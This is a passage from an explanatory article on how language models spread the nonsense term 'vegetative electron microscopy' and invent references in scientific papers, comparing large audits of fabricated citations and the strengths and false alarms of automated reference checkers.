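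The Farsi explanation is probably right for the early papers, but the evidence is still circumstantial. Snoswell and colleagues support it with a Google Translate screenshot showing how similar the two words are. A stronger test would be to find the Farsi text the authors or their translators worked from and check whether the word was mistyped there and then translated correctly, or typed correctly and then misread by the translator or translation program.

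### The completion test

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, of Queensland University of Technology, tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving several models snippets of the original papers and checking whether each continued with the nonsense term or with something sensible. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, which includes an interview with Witzenberger, specifies that the snippets came from the two 1950s papers. GPT-2 and Google's BERT (2018) did not produce the phrase. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) produced it consistently, and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both from 2024, still did.

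The researchers also looked at completion probabilities. A completion probability is the probability that a model gives to one particular continuation of a text. Since the model predicts one word or fragment at a time, the probability of a whole phrase is a product. If each word counts as one fragment, then

P(vegetative electron microscopy | text) = P(vegetative | text) × P(electron | text + "vegetative") × P(microscopy | text + "vegetative electron")

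If, for example, the three factors are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the phrase has a probability of 0.135, or 13.5 percent. The second factor is the most informative because in ordinary English "vegetative" comes before words like "cell" or "growth" and almost never before "electron". A model that gives "electron" a high probability there has probably learned the phrase.

Snoswell and colleagues published one measurement, from a version of GPT-3.5 that continues text instead of chatting. Its 17 most likely completions were all "vegetative electron microscopy", and these were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. The ratio doesn't show how likely the phrase was, since 44 percent against 20 and 0.44 percent against 0.20 both give 2.2. The team described the test in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public, and the article doesn't give the number of snippets tested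 or how often each model completed them with the phrase.

Even so, the result would be hard to explain if GPT-3 had not seen the phrase. Models can sometimes complete a passage they never saw in that exact form by combining near-duplicates and shorter overlapping pieces, but those pieces would still have to contain something like "vegetative electron", which hardly anyone had written before 2020. If the snippets were themselves jumbled text from the misread pages, a capable model might have just continued the jumble. The researchers could test this by trying misread pages from other journals and checking whether the models run those columns together too.

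The team then compared what was known about the models' training text to work out where the phrase in GPT-3's output came from, and named Common Crawl as the most likely source. This fits the pattern across the models, since GPT-2 and BERT were not trained on Common Crawl. According to Freethink, the team could trace the phrase this way only because OpenAI had listed Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3.

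It would fit other explanations too. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion, and larger models memorize more of the rare passages in their training text. A bigger GPT-2 trained on the same text might also have learned the phrase, if the text contained it. GPT-3's training text also included collections of books. BERT is a poor comparison because it learned to fill in hidden words, not to continue a passage.

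Searching Common Crawl itself would be more convincing. Snoswell and colleagues point out that the archive runs to millions of gigabytes, which is too much for most researchers outside large technology companies. But researchers could use its index of web addresses to check whether the crawler had collected the few pages known to have contained the phrase before 2020. If it had, the phrase was available to GPT-3's developers, though they may still have filtered those pages out.

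### From a stored phrase to a printed one

Freethink reported that the Queensland team had "seemingly proven" Magazinov's theory, but the team's test supports only the claim that models had learned the phrase from digitized text. The theory also holds that models then wrote the phrase into papers, which needs separate evidence.

The difference matters because the test used an unusual prompt. Researchers are more likely to ask a chatbot to polish or translate a description of their own experiment than to continue a page of 1950s bacteriology. In such descriptions, "scanning electron microscopy" is an extremely common phrase, while "vegetative electron microscopy" appears in the model's training data a few times at most. A commenter at Language Hat made this objection before the Queensland team had published anything, arguing that language models tend to repeat common phrases rather than one-offs.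 A model can complete the old passage with the nonsense term every time and still never use it elsewhere.

The papers don't look much like the work of chatbots either. The earliest came out before GPT-3. Tens of thousands of papers a year mention scanning electron microscopy, and authors all over the world now use chatbots to write English. If chatbots changed "scanning" to "vegetative" in even one in a hundred of the microscopy papers they were used to write, there should have been well over the 22 cases found by April 2025, and they should have come from many countries. Most of the cases Magazinov found had Iranian authors. Mistranslation, or copying among a small group of authors, explains this pattern better.

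Models might explain why the phrase became more common in the 2020s, and this increase led Snoswell and colleagues to examine them. But a term already in print can also spread by copying, and the same typing error can happen again whenever someone writes about microscopy in Farsi.

The case most likely to involve a language model is a review of research on agricultural waste, which the Elsevier journal *Industrial Crops and Products* published in February 2024, when chatbots were already in wide use. A commenter at Language Hat looked up the sentence containing the term and found that it summarizes someone else's work, a 2011 study in which Moosavi and Yousefi used bacteria to make cellulose from date syrup. Another commenter added that the 2011 study had used scanning electron microscopy, so "scanning" became "vegetative" somewhere between the study and the review. Some commenters suspected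 a language model. However, two of the review's authors were based in Iran and might have worked from notes in Farsi, or they might have copied the description from another paper that already had the error.

A saved chat or a dated draft could show how the phrase got into a single paper, if the authors shared one. For the papers as a group, an experiment would be more practical. Researchers could take correct descriptions of scanning electron microscopy in English and Farsi, ask the models that were available at the time to polish, summarize and translate them, and count how often "vegetative" appears. They should also include Farsi descriptions with the wrong letter. If the phrase appears only in translations of these, the models are passing on a human typing error, which they could do without having learned the phrase.

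Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the completion test on 2026 models. Snoswell and colleagues wrote that the term "may now be permanently embedded" in AI systems, but the newest models they name date from 2024. A repeat would also be harder to interpret now, because many websites have explained the error and reproduced the scanned passage since early 2025. A new model could complete the passage because those pages were in its training data. A more useful test would check whether new models ever use the phrase when they describe an experiment.

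The same gap affects the idea of a digital fossil, which Snoswell and colleagues describe as "preserved and reinforced" in AI systems and nearly impossible to remove. The completion test is good evidence that models preserved the phrase, at least until 2024. The test did not examine reinforcement, which would require models to write the phrase into new texts that later models learn from.

Freethink compares the phrase to Google's advice to put glue on pizza, which the news site 404 Media traced to a Reddit post, but the two are probably different problems. Google's AI answers draw on search results, so the joke most likely came from retrieval and could disappear as soon as the search results changed.

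Completion tests also can't find a digital fossil that nobody has noticed, because the researcher has to know the phrase in advance. Snoswell and colleagues think it's highly likely that language models contain other nonsense terms, but their evidence comes from this one term.

### How the publishers responded

Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen paper in 2024, but the phrase was at most a small part of the reason. Retraction Watch quotes a notice that lists "nonstandard phrases" among several concerns about a group of articles, including compromised peer review and irrelevant references. Nicholas Wise, a research-fraud investigator at the University of Cambridge, had also matched the paper to a Farsi Telegram advertisement offering authorship. As of February 2025, it was the only retracted paper containing the phrase. Snoswell and colleagues describe the retraction as contested.

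The publisher MDPI corrected another paper, changing "vegetative electron microscopy" to "scanning electron microscopy" and "extracellular cells" to "extracellular membrane", and removing some irrelevant citations. The first change is a little more evidence for the Farsi explanation, since it confirms that the phrase had replaced "scanning electron microscopy".

If that explanation is right, the phrase alone is weak evidence of misconduct, because an honest author can misplace a dot without using a paper mill or AI. Fraud investigators treat the phrase as a sign of a paper mill, and Snoswell and colleagues write that screening tools flag it as a sign of possible AI-generated text. A single occurrence is a good reason to read the rest of the paper carefully, but if nothing else is wrong, a correction should be enough.

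Elsevier at first refused to correct the review of agricultural waste. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor-in-chief accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". This makes little sense, because the sentence is about cellulose made by bacteria, and the study it summarizes used an ordinary scanning electron microscope. Magazinov mocked the idea that bacterial cellulose was a "vegetative structure". He had also pointed out on PubPeer that the review's senior author was an editor at the same journal, and had accused two co-authors of "massive self-citation", which Elsevier said it was still investigating. By mid-April 2025 the publisher had stopped defending the phrase and issued a correction.

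## Invented references: how models produce them and how many are in print

There is little evidence that language models put "vegetative electron microscopy" into papers. The evidence on hallucinated references is much better, because a program can check whether cited works exist by looking up millions of titles and counting the ones it fails to find.

### Building a reference without looking it up

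*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical invented reference from a 2025 paper on computing education. The 2025 paper cites "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study" by "Andrew et al. Luxton-Reilly", on pages 36 to 42 of a 2020 conference volume. Andrew Luxton-Reilly is real and co-wrote *Testing Our Foundations*, but no article with that title exists, and no article in that volume begins on page 36.

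A model that cannot look anything up writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by adding one likely fragment after another. If the passage is about beginners' programming errors, a likely author is someone whose name often appears in reference lists on that subject, a likely title combines phrases common in the field, and a likely venue is a conference that publishes such work. Each part fits the parts before it, but nothing in the process checks whether the article exists. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds that references follow rigid templates, which models imitate easily, so an invented reference looks as tidy as a real one.

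The same process produces correct references to famous papers, because the training corpus contains their titles many times next to the right names. When Xu and colleagues repeated their prompts, the titles returned most often belonged to well-known papers such as "U-Net" in computer vision. Other references are partly correct. A second example from Denny and colleagues has the real title of a 2023 paper with the wrong year and three wrong authors.

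Models should therefore invent more references on less familiar topics, and GPT-4o did so in one study. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health and searched for every work it cited. According to Naser, GPT-4o invented 6 percent of the references on major depression, but 28 to 29 percent of those on less visible conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

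The names in hallucinated references fit this account too. Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in such references on arXiv were 22.2 percent less likely than usual to match a real researcher. Those who did match had published 68.8 percent more papers than authors named in comparable real references. A prolific author's name appears in more reference lists, so a model is more likely to generate it.

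### Thirteen models asked for reading lists

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science, in batches of 10, 20 or 30. They ran each request with and without online search and step-by-step reasoning. Their program searched bibliographic databases and the web for each title, and counted a reference as invalid if the closest title it found differed by more than about one or two words. Of 331,809 usable references, 50.29 percent were invalid. The researchers checked 400 of the invalid ones by hand and agreed with the program on 392.

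DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate of invalid references, at 14.23 percent, and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B had the highest, at 94.93 percent. The rate was 21.84 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.92 percent for GPT-5 and 59.47 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rates also varied by field, from an average of 28.80 percent in language processing to 80.19 percent in digital libraries. Of the references dated 2000, 27.61 percent were invalid, compared with 98.75 percent of those dated 2025. The 2025 figure is unsurprising because the models' training text contained few or no papers from that year.

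These rates depend heavily on the set-up. The prompt demanded a fixed number of references, so a model that had learned too few real ones had to invent the rest or return a short list. If that were the main cause, however, batches of 30 should have had a higher share of wrong references than batches of 10, and batch size made no consistent difference. Grok 4 Fast got every reference in the field of artificial intelligence wrong, mostly by combining titles from the examples in the prompt. Xu and colleagues treat the figures as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of what happens when people write papers.

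The ranking is also out of date. The 13 models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the models of late 2026. Rates can fall a lot between generations. Naser cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which GPT-3.5 invented 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 invented 18 percent.

### Why tools with search still produce some

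Search gives a model real records to work from, but in most tools the model still writes the reference itself. It can answer without searching, write a reference from memory when the search finds nothing suitable, or garble a record it did find. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses given by such systems are fabricated. These systems include agents that search repeatedly before writing a long report.

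In the test by Xu and colleagues, search made no consistent difference. This is weak evidence against search, because they turned it on through a third-party service that may not have activated the companies' own search tools. Tools built around retrieval can do much better. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a study of questions about surgery for a birth defect of the urethra, verified all 47 references from the medical service OpenEvidence. DeepSeek had invented 13 of its 39 references. Gemini 2.5 Pro had invented none of its 40, but 34 were mentions of guidelines too vague to look up.

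Authors can also get invented references without asking for any sources. In July 2026 the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the aging brain, partly because most of its dozen or so references were untraceable. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify papers in the PubMed database, and asked it to format them as references. A PubMed ID contains no title or author, so unless the model looks it up, it can only write something plausible.

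Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, described a similar experience to 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. He had a chatbot polish a commentary and, knowing that such tools hallucinate, checked all the references. After several rounds of revision, a journal editor asked about a reference that did not exist. The chatbot had added it, and Topaz had missed it. He then decided to find out how many invented references were in print.

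### Counting the excess: Zhao and colleagues

Zhao and colleagues' study is the broadest so far. It covers 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated January 2020 or later. The papers come from three preprint repositories (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which specializes in social science and law) and from PubMed Central, which holds biomedical journal articles.

The researchers searched for each title in an index built from two large databases and matched 95.1 percent of the references. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works, such as news articles, and cleaned up badly extracted titles. The program searched again, which left 1.54 percent unmatched. A last search on Google Scholar found some of these.

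The researchers did not try to sort real works from inventions one by one among the references that were still unmatched. They used the fact that the unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and treated that level as the ordinary error rate:

hallucinated share ≈ unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023

If 1 percent of references were unmatched before 2023 and 1.27 percent are now, for example, the estimate is 0.27 percent. The actual calculation uses a regression, but the idea is the same. The results for August 2025 were:

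| Repository | Papers studied | Hallucinated share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues extended these trends to December and estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025. The total is approximate. Nearly two thirds of the August number comes from PubMed Central, where the archive-wide estimate is evidently extrapolated from the 10 percent sample. The total also counts some references twice, once in a preprint and again in the journal version. The SSRN rate is uncertain too, because 767 hallucinated references at 1.91 percent implies only about 40,000 references in total that month.

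The paper describes the total as very likely a lower bound. The method catches only invented titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. It also accepts any title that Google Scholar shows several papers citing, so a fabrication that has already been copied into several papers passes too. The total could also be too high if something else made real references harder to match after 2022, such as databases falling behind the growing number of publications.

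This is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44). The same holds for individual papers.

The researchers also tested whether a few careless authors caused most of the problem. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references are unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half are unmatched rose by only 0.1. PubMed Central shows the same pattern, with rises of 1.4 and 0.02 points. So the typical affected paper has a few invented references among many real ones. Authors who cite invented references tend to be less experienced and to work alone or in small teams. The problem is less common in the most cited tenth of biomedical journals and more common in the least cited tenth, with no clear trend in between.

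### Confirming cases: the Lancet audit

Topaz and four colleagues published their count as a letter to The Lancet in May 2026. They used 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in the part of PubMed Central that is open for reuse. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), these papers contain 125.6 million references, and the team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed ID.

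For each of these references, the program fetched the record belonging to its ID and compared the two. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), filters then removed false alarms, and the program searched for the remaining references in four databases, including Google Scholar. It recorded an ordinary error if it found the work under another ID and classed the reference as fabricated if it found nothing.

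The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one. The rate rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate. News reports often give a twelvefold increase, which refers to fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That figure rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

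The team put the system's precision at 91 percent, meaning that about nine in ten of the references it called fabricated really were. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that this check covered 500 records and that the letter leaves out considerable detail about the methods (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). The team did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system catches, so "one in 277" is better read as "at least roughly one in 277".

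The audit also doesn't show how the references were made. Topaz's team lists paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes. In 2025, one surgical journal published 11 papers by the same two core authors, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. That pattern looks more like a paper mill than an honest author misled by a chatbot, though a paper mill may also use a chatbot.

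### Why the two studies are so far apart

Zhao and colleagues estimate that about 8,000 hallucinated references appeared in PubMed Central in one month, while Topaz's team found about 4,000 over three years. The figures differ partly because the three years include 2023, when such references were still rare.

Comparing rates from about the same time removes most of this effect. The papers in Zhao and colleagues' biomedical sample have 51 references on average, so the August 2025 rate of 0.27 percent comes to about 1,390 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team found 51.3 per 10,000 a few months later. The rates still differ 27-fold, although the later date should have made the difference smaller.

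The definitions don't explain much of it either, since both studies look for titles that match no existing work. The most important difference is probably the PubMed ID. A paper that doesn't exist has no ID, so an invented reference could enter the Lancet audit only if it carried the ID of some other paper. This can happen if a chatbot makes up a number that is already in use. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report suggested that publishers' software also attaches IDs to fake references by matching them to the nearest real paper. But many invented references must have no ID at all, and the audit left these out. (*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes the checked references as having either a PubMed ID or a DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to an article. The argument is the same, because an invented paper has no DOI of its own.)

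The audit left out 28.5 million references, or 23 percent. If Zhao and colleagues' rate is right and nearly all hallucinated references are in that group, they would make up about 1.2 percent of it, which is possible. The two results are therefore compatible, though nobody has checked the excluded references to confirm this explanation. The same reader pointed to an article that such an audit would miss. It was published in 2025 in a materials science journal outside PubMed and has at least nine invented references, some credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

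The counting methods also contribute. Measuring the excess over a baseline can overcount invented references, because it includes every additional reference that the program failed to match, whatever the reason. The Lancet audit counts only references that survived several filters designed to remove doubtful cases, so it almost certainly undercounts.

Zhao and colleagues' estimate is probably closer to the true size of the problem in biomedicine. But it doesn't identify any individual hallucinated references, whereas publishers could use Topaz's list to correct the papers on it.

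The studies agree better on the trend. Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026) reports that the share of affected articles by scientists in the Netherlands has risen sevenfold since ChatGPT came out. Both large studies find that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, but they explain the delay differently. Topaz's team points to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper. This can't be the whole explanation, because 200 days from early 2023 is still 2023, and preprint servers, which don't wait for journals, show the same delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came with AI search and research assistants, which supply references automatically. This fits the dates, but they have no data on which tools the papers' authors used.

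### Conference papers

Several teams have audited computer science conferences, where people can check every suspicious reference by hand. Xu and colleagues ran their program on 56,381 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at eight conferences on machine learning and computer security. It flagged 2,530 references, which 16 assistants spent about a month checking. They confirmed 739 as invalid: 603 were untraceable, and the rest had serious errors such as a wrong title. The 739 references appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07 percent of those examined.

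The yearly share stayed between 0.76 and 0.98 percent until 2024 and reached 1.61 percent in 2025. The rate from before chatbots would account for more than half of the 2025 figure. Untraceable references also appeared in earlier papers. A 2022 security paper, for example, cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from a conference whose proceedings contain no such paper.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found that hallucinated references rose much more steeply in language processing. Of 17,842 papers at three conference series, 20 from 2024 (0.28 percent of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.59 percent) contained at least one. At EMNLP, the last conference of 2025, the share was 3.7 percent. The true numbers are probably higher, because they examined only references that mention arXiv or the field's own conferences and stopped at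 the first confirmed case in each paper. They also warn that an author may have copied a bad reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using AI.

Denny and colleagues used a stricter rule for computing education, counting a reference only if it contained verifiably false information. They did not count references that merely left out a co-author, although a published scheme for classifying hallucinated references would have included them. They found 3 references that met their rule at the field's largest conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3 percent of papers contained at least one. Many other suspicious references were correct in the paper itself and wrong only in the publisher's database.

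*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) gives the highest figures, estimating that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 has at least two likely hallucinated references. Other counts of the same conferences are far lower. The detection company GPTZero found 100 fake citations in 51 of 4,841 NeurIPS papers from 2025, or about 1 percent of papers, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in only 11 USENIX Security papers over six years, while the estimate in *Phantom References* would mean about 22 in 2025 alone.

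Russinovich and colleagues also count references that give a real title but a substantially wrong list of authors, which a title search would not catch. This may explain part of the gap, but Zhao and colleagues cite earlier estimates that such cases are fairly rare. Russinovich and colleagues' program may also raise more false alarms, or the other programs may miss more.

By a rough calculation, if one paper in twenty has two hallucinated references and the average paper has 39 references, at least 0.25 percent of references are hallucinated. That is not far below the 0.39 percent that Zhao and colleagues found for arXiv. Xu and colleagues' results for 2025 come to only about 0.05 percent. They found no errors in 400 references that their program had accepted, but this sample is too small to rule out a rate of 0.39 percent. At that rate, a sample of 400 would contain fewer than two bad references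 on average, and about one such sample in five would contain none.

### What the counts leave out

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the Lancet analysis "simplistic" in comments to Retraction Watch. He objected mainly that it treats all references alike. Some function almost as data because the paper's conclusions depend on them, while others only fill out a sentence in the introduction. The sarcastically titled blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes a related response to GPTZero's findings from the organizers of NeurIPS. They argued that an author may have given a chatbot a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference, and that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate the paper's content.

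The objection is a good reason not to use the counts as a measure of damage. In one paper in the audit, on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, so the evidence for its claims is mostly missing. But 91 percent of the affected papers have only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz thinks many of these are honest mistakes. The counts are still useful for measuring how often nobody checked. Some readers also argue that authors who cite a nonexistent paper can't have read it, so the rest of their work deserves less trust. That is often fair, though Topaz's own commentary nearly went to print with such a reference after he had checked the list.

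Review articles are the most worrying case because their purpose is to summarize other papers and doctors rely on them. The Lancet audit found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 reviews and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. But reviews have longer reference lists, so the difference may not reflect less care with each reference.

To answer Hosseini properly, someone would have to read the sentences that cite the fabricated works and judge what depends on them. This is feasible for the 4,046 references in the Lancet audit but impossible for Zhao and colleagues' 146,932, because that figure is a statistical estimate, not a list.

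Hosseini thinks the "bigger and more important problem" is AI-generated references that are real but inaccurate, biased or incomplete. A title search can confirm that a paper exists and that the reference describes it correctly, but not that the paper supports the claim it is cited for. *Citation integrity in the AI era* notes that the cited study may, for example, concern different patients, support only a weaker conclusion, or contradict the claim.

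AI tools often cite pages that don't support the claims attached to them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a 2025 benchmark of AI-written research reports, in which the cited pages supported the claims 94 percent of the time for Claude with search and 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research. The tools may also be biased in which sources they select. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with hallucinated references, even the real references lean toward prominent authors.

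Zhao and colleagues also believe that misused real references are more common in print than invented ones. They are very likely right, because invented references are still rare, but no study of comparable size has counted the misused ones. It would also be hard to tell how many are due to AI, since people misrepresented the papers they cited long before chatbots. Researchers would need a baseline from before 2023, which would mean comparing a large sample of older claims with the papers cited for them.

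## How reference checkers work and how they go wrong

A reference checker may fail to find a real work because it misread the reference, searched the wrong database or compared titles too strictly. In one audit of AI papers, all 939 references that the author had reported as phantoms were false alarms.

### From a PDF to a verdict

Xu and colleagues describe every step of CiteVerifier, the program they used to study conference papers. The program extracts the reference list from a paper's PDF and passes each entry to GROBID, a tool that splits a reference into fields such as author, title, venue and year. Splitting references is difficult because citation styles put the fields in different orders, and text taken from a PDF often contains stray hyphens and misread characters.

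The program then searches for the title, first in a store of references it has already verified, then in a local copy of DBLP (a computer science bibliography), and then in Google Scholar. If these fail, it searches the web, where it may find technical reports and very recent preprints. As a last resort, a language model splits the raw text into fields again, in case GROBID split it incorrectly, and the program repeats the search.

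A search usually returns something, so the program has to decide whether the title it found is the one it was looking for. It uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one piece of text into another. Turning "basilar" into "basal" takes three edits: change the "i" to "a", then delete the last two letters. The usual way to convert this into a score is

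similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

which gives 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. CiteVerifier accepts a reference if its best match scores above 0.9.

Xu and colleagues chose this threshold because only 0.4 percent of references in published papers score 0.9 or less, compared with about half of those that language models wrote on request. Some errors still pass. If a reference to the computer vision paper "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" had "Training" in place of "Learning", it would be three edits away in a title of 44 characters, score 0.93 and pass. The program can also fail to match a reference to a real article. It found no match for "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", which a 2021 paper cites. The article exists, but its real title spells out both abbreviations and adds a long subtitle.

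About seven in ten of the references that CiteVerifier flagged in the conference papers were false alarms, despite the fallback searches. Of the 2,530 flagged references, 1,301 were real papers and 490 were websites, code repositories and other non-academic sources.

### The 939 phantoms

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects a much worse failure. The first version of this preprint, from January 2026, examined 50 recent survey papers on language models and reported that 17.0 percent of their citations could not be resolved. It treated this "Phantom Rate" as evidence that made-up bibliographic details were endemic. İlter then re-audited the same papers and found that none of the 939 supposed phantoms was a fabricated reference.

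İlter lists four errors in the first version. One was finding DOIs with a "greedy" search pattern, which matches as many characters as it can. Suppose a reference ends with the DOI 10.1000/abc123 and the extracted text has no space before the next word, "Available". The checker may then look up "10.1000/abc123Available", which doesn't exist, and wrongly report a real article as nonexistent.

The program also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. That can't have created any phantoms, but it hid most of the real fabrications, since nine of the 13 that İlter eventually found were in those papers. The remaining errors were in the reporting. The statistics for individual papers can't be reproduced, and the study period was four and a half months, not 16 as the preprint stated.

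For the re-audit, İlter took each paper's bibliography from its LaTeX source, the file used to typeset the paper, instead of from the PDF text. The new program looked up 9,281 references in the DOI system, arXiv and two large databases, Crossref and OpenAlex. It never treated a failed lookup as proof that a work did not exist. İlter searched again for the unresolved and partly matched references, this time also comparing authors, and judged them by hand. Of 9,012 checkable references, 13 were fabricated, or 0.14 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.25), which means the original figure was more than 100 times too high.

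İlter calls nine of the 13 "chimeric references". They combine the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and two of them have the real work's correct arXiv identifier. A program that only checks whether an identifier leads to a paper will accept those two, and one that compares titles will accept any chimera whose title has changed by only a few letters. Comparing authors should catch all nine, but the automated comparison flagged only two. The first version had wrongly reported hundreds of references as fabricated, and a better program could still have missed most of the real fabrications.

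In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found a similar weakness when they tested 12 language models as checkers without access to any database. Almost every model did worst on titles that differed from a real one by a word or two and on author lists swapped between papers.

İlter's correction undermines the largest counts less. Zhao and colleagues subtract the unmatched rate from before ChatGPT, which cancels out extraction errors that were equally common then. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, the Lancet audit took its references from structured XML files, so it didn't depend on PDF text. A single audit of recent PDFs has neither an earlier baseline nor structured references, and I would not trust its rate until somebody had checked the flagged references by hand.

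### Two other checkers and what they flag

Checkers also differ in what they count as an error. In RefChecker, Russinovich and colleagues count only works that do not exist and author lists that differ substantially from the real ones, including chimeras with invented authors. They do not count a wrong year or venue, a preprint that has since become a journal article, or a small variation in a name.

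Russinovich's *RefChecker* documents a program that searches five databases for each reference. The program marks a reference for closer inspection if none of the databases has it, or if its DOI, arXiv number or web address leads to a different work. It also marks references with three or more authors if fewer than 60 percent of the names match. A language model then searches the web for each marked reference. If it finds a probable source, the program compares the title, authors and year again before it rates fabrication as likely, unlikely or uncertain. One scan of a whole conference cost about four cents per paper.

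False alarms are a bigger problem. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents; 33 of the references had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33, more than any other program, but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references but missed 15 bad ones. HalRef flagged 73 percent of the bad references and 75 percent of the good ones, which is no better than flagging at random.

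The test is small, and it may be unfair to RefChecker, which reports ordinary errors as well as likely fabrications. In an example from its documentation, it reports an error because a paper cites "Minh-Thang Luong" and the database has "Thang Luong". If the testers counted such messages as flags, the 36 would overstate how often RefChecker reports likely fabrications.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares its own checker with general language models and GPTZero's commercial tool. The checker divides the work among several AI agents, which extract the reference, look for it among references already verified, search the web and scholarly databases, and judge the evidence. One test set consists of clean bibliographic records, some of which the researchers altered to make fakes. The other contains genuine and fake references from real manuscripts.

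| Checker | Fakes caught in manuscripts (of 467) | Genuine references flagged in manuscripts (of 2,889) | Genuine references flagged in the generated set (of 3,586) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 366 | 1,379 (48%) | 0 |
| GPTZero | 338 | 1,358 (47%) | 623 (17%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 349 | 756 (26%) | 3,364 (94%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 | 412 (14%) | 511 (14%) |
| CiteAudit | 444 | 149 (5%) | 136 (4%) |

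GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of the genuine references in manuscripts, but none of those in the generated set. Messier formatting in the manuscripts seems an unlikely explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on the clean records. Shi and colleagues also found that commercial models don't reliably search when told to, so some of the verdicts may be guesses from memory.

They argue that the two sets give consistent results, and support this with a statistical test. But the test covers only how often GPTZero caught the fakes, which was 72 percent in both sets. The false alarm rates in the table are plainly inconsistent, and they matter more to an honest author.

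CiteAudit did best on the manuscripts, but the same team built the checker and the test. Its figures were also better in an earlier version of the paper. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reported those earlier results, in which CiteAudit caught all 467 fakes and flagged only 100 genuine references.

Other tests suggest caution about using a language model as the judge. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references each, half of them valid, and the average accuracy was 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The most accurate model, ERNIE, reached 56 percent by rejecting almost everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. Newer models do better. In the test by Kim and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91 percent of the fakes but also flagged 15 percent of the real references.

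Search tools don't necessarily help. When Kim and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 use a lookup tool, its false alarm rate more than tripled, to 43 percent. Models with such tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found nothing, although databases routinely lack real papers. Recent papers are also harder to check. Without tools, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41 percent of the real references in the main test and 76 percent of those from 2024 and 2025, many of which were too new for its training data.

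### Why most alarms are false

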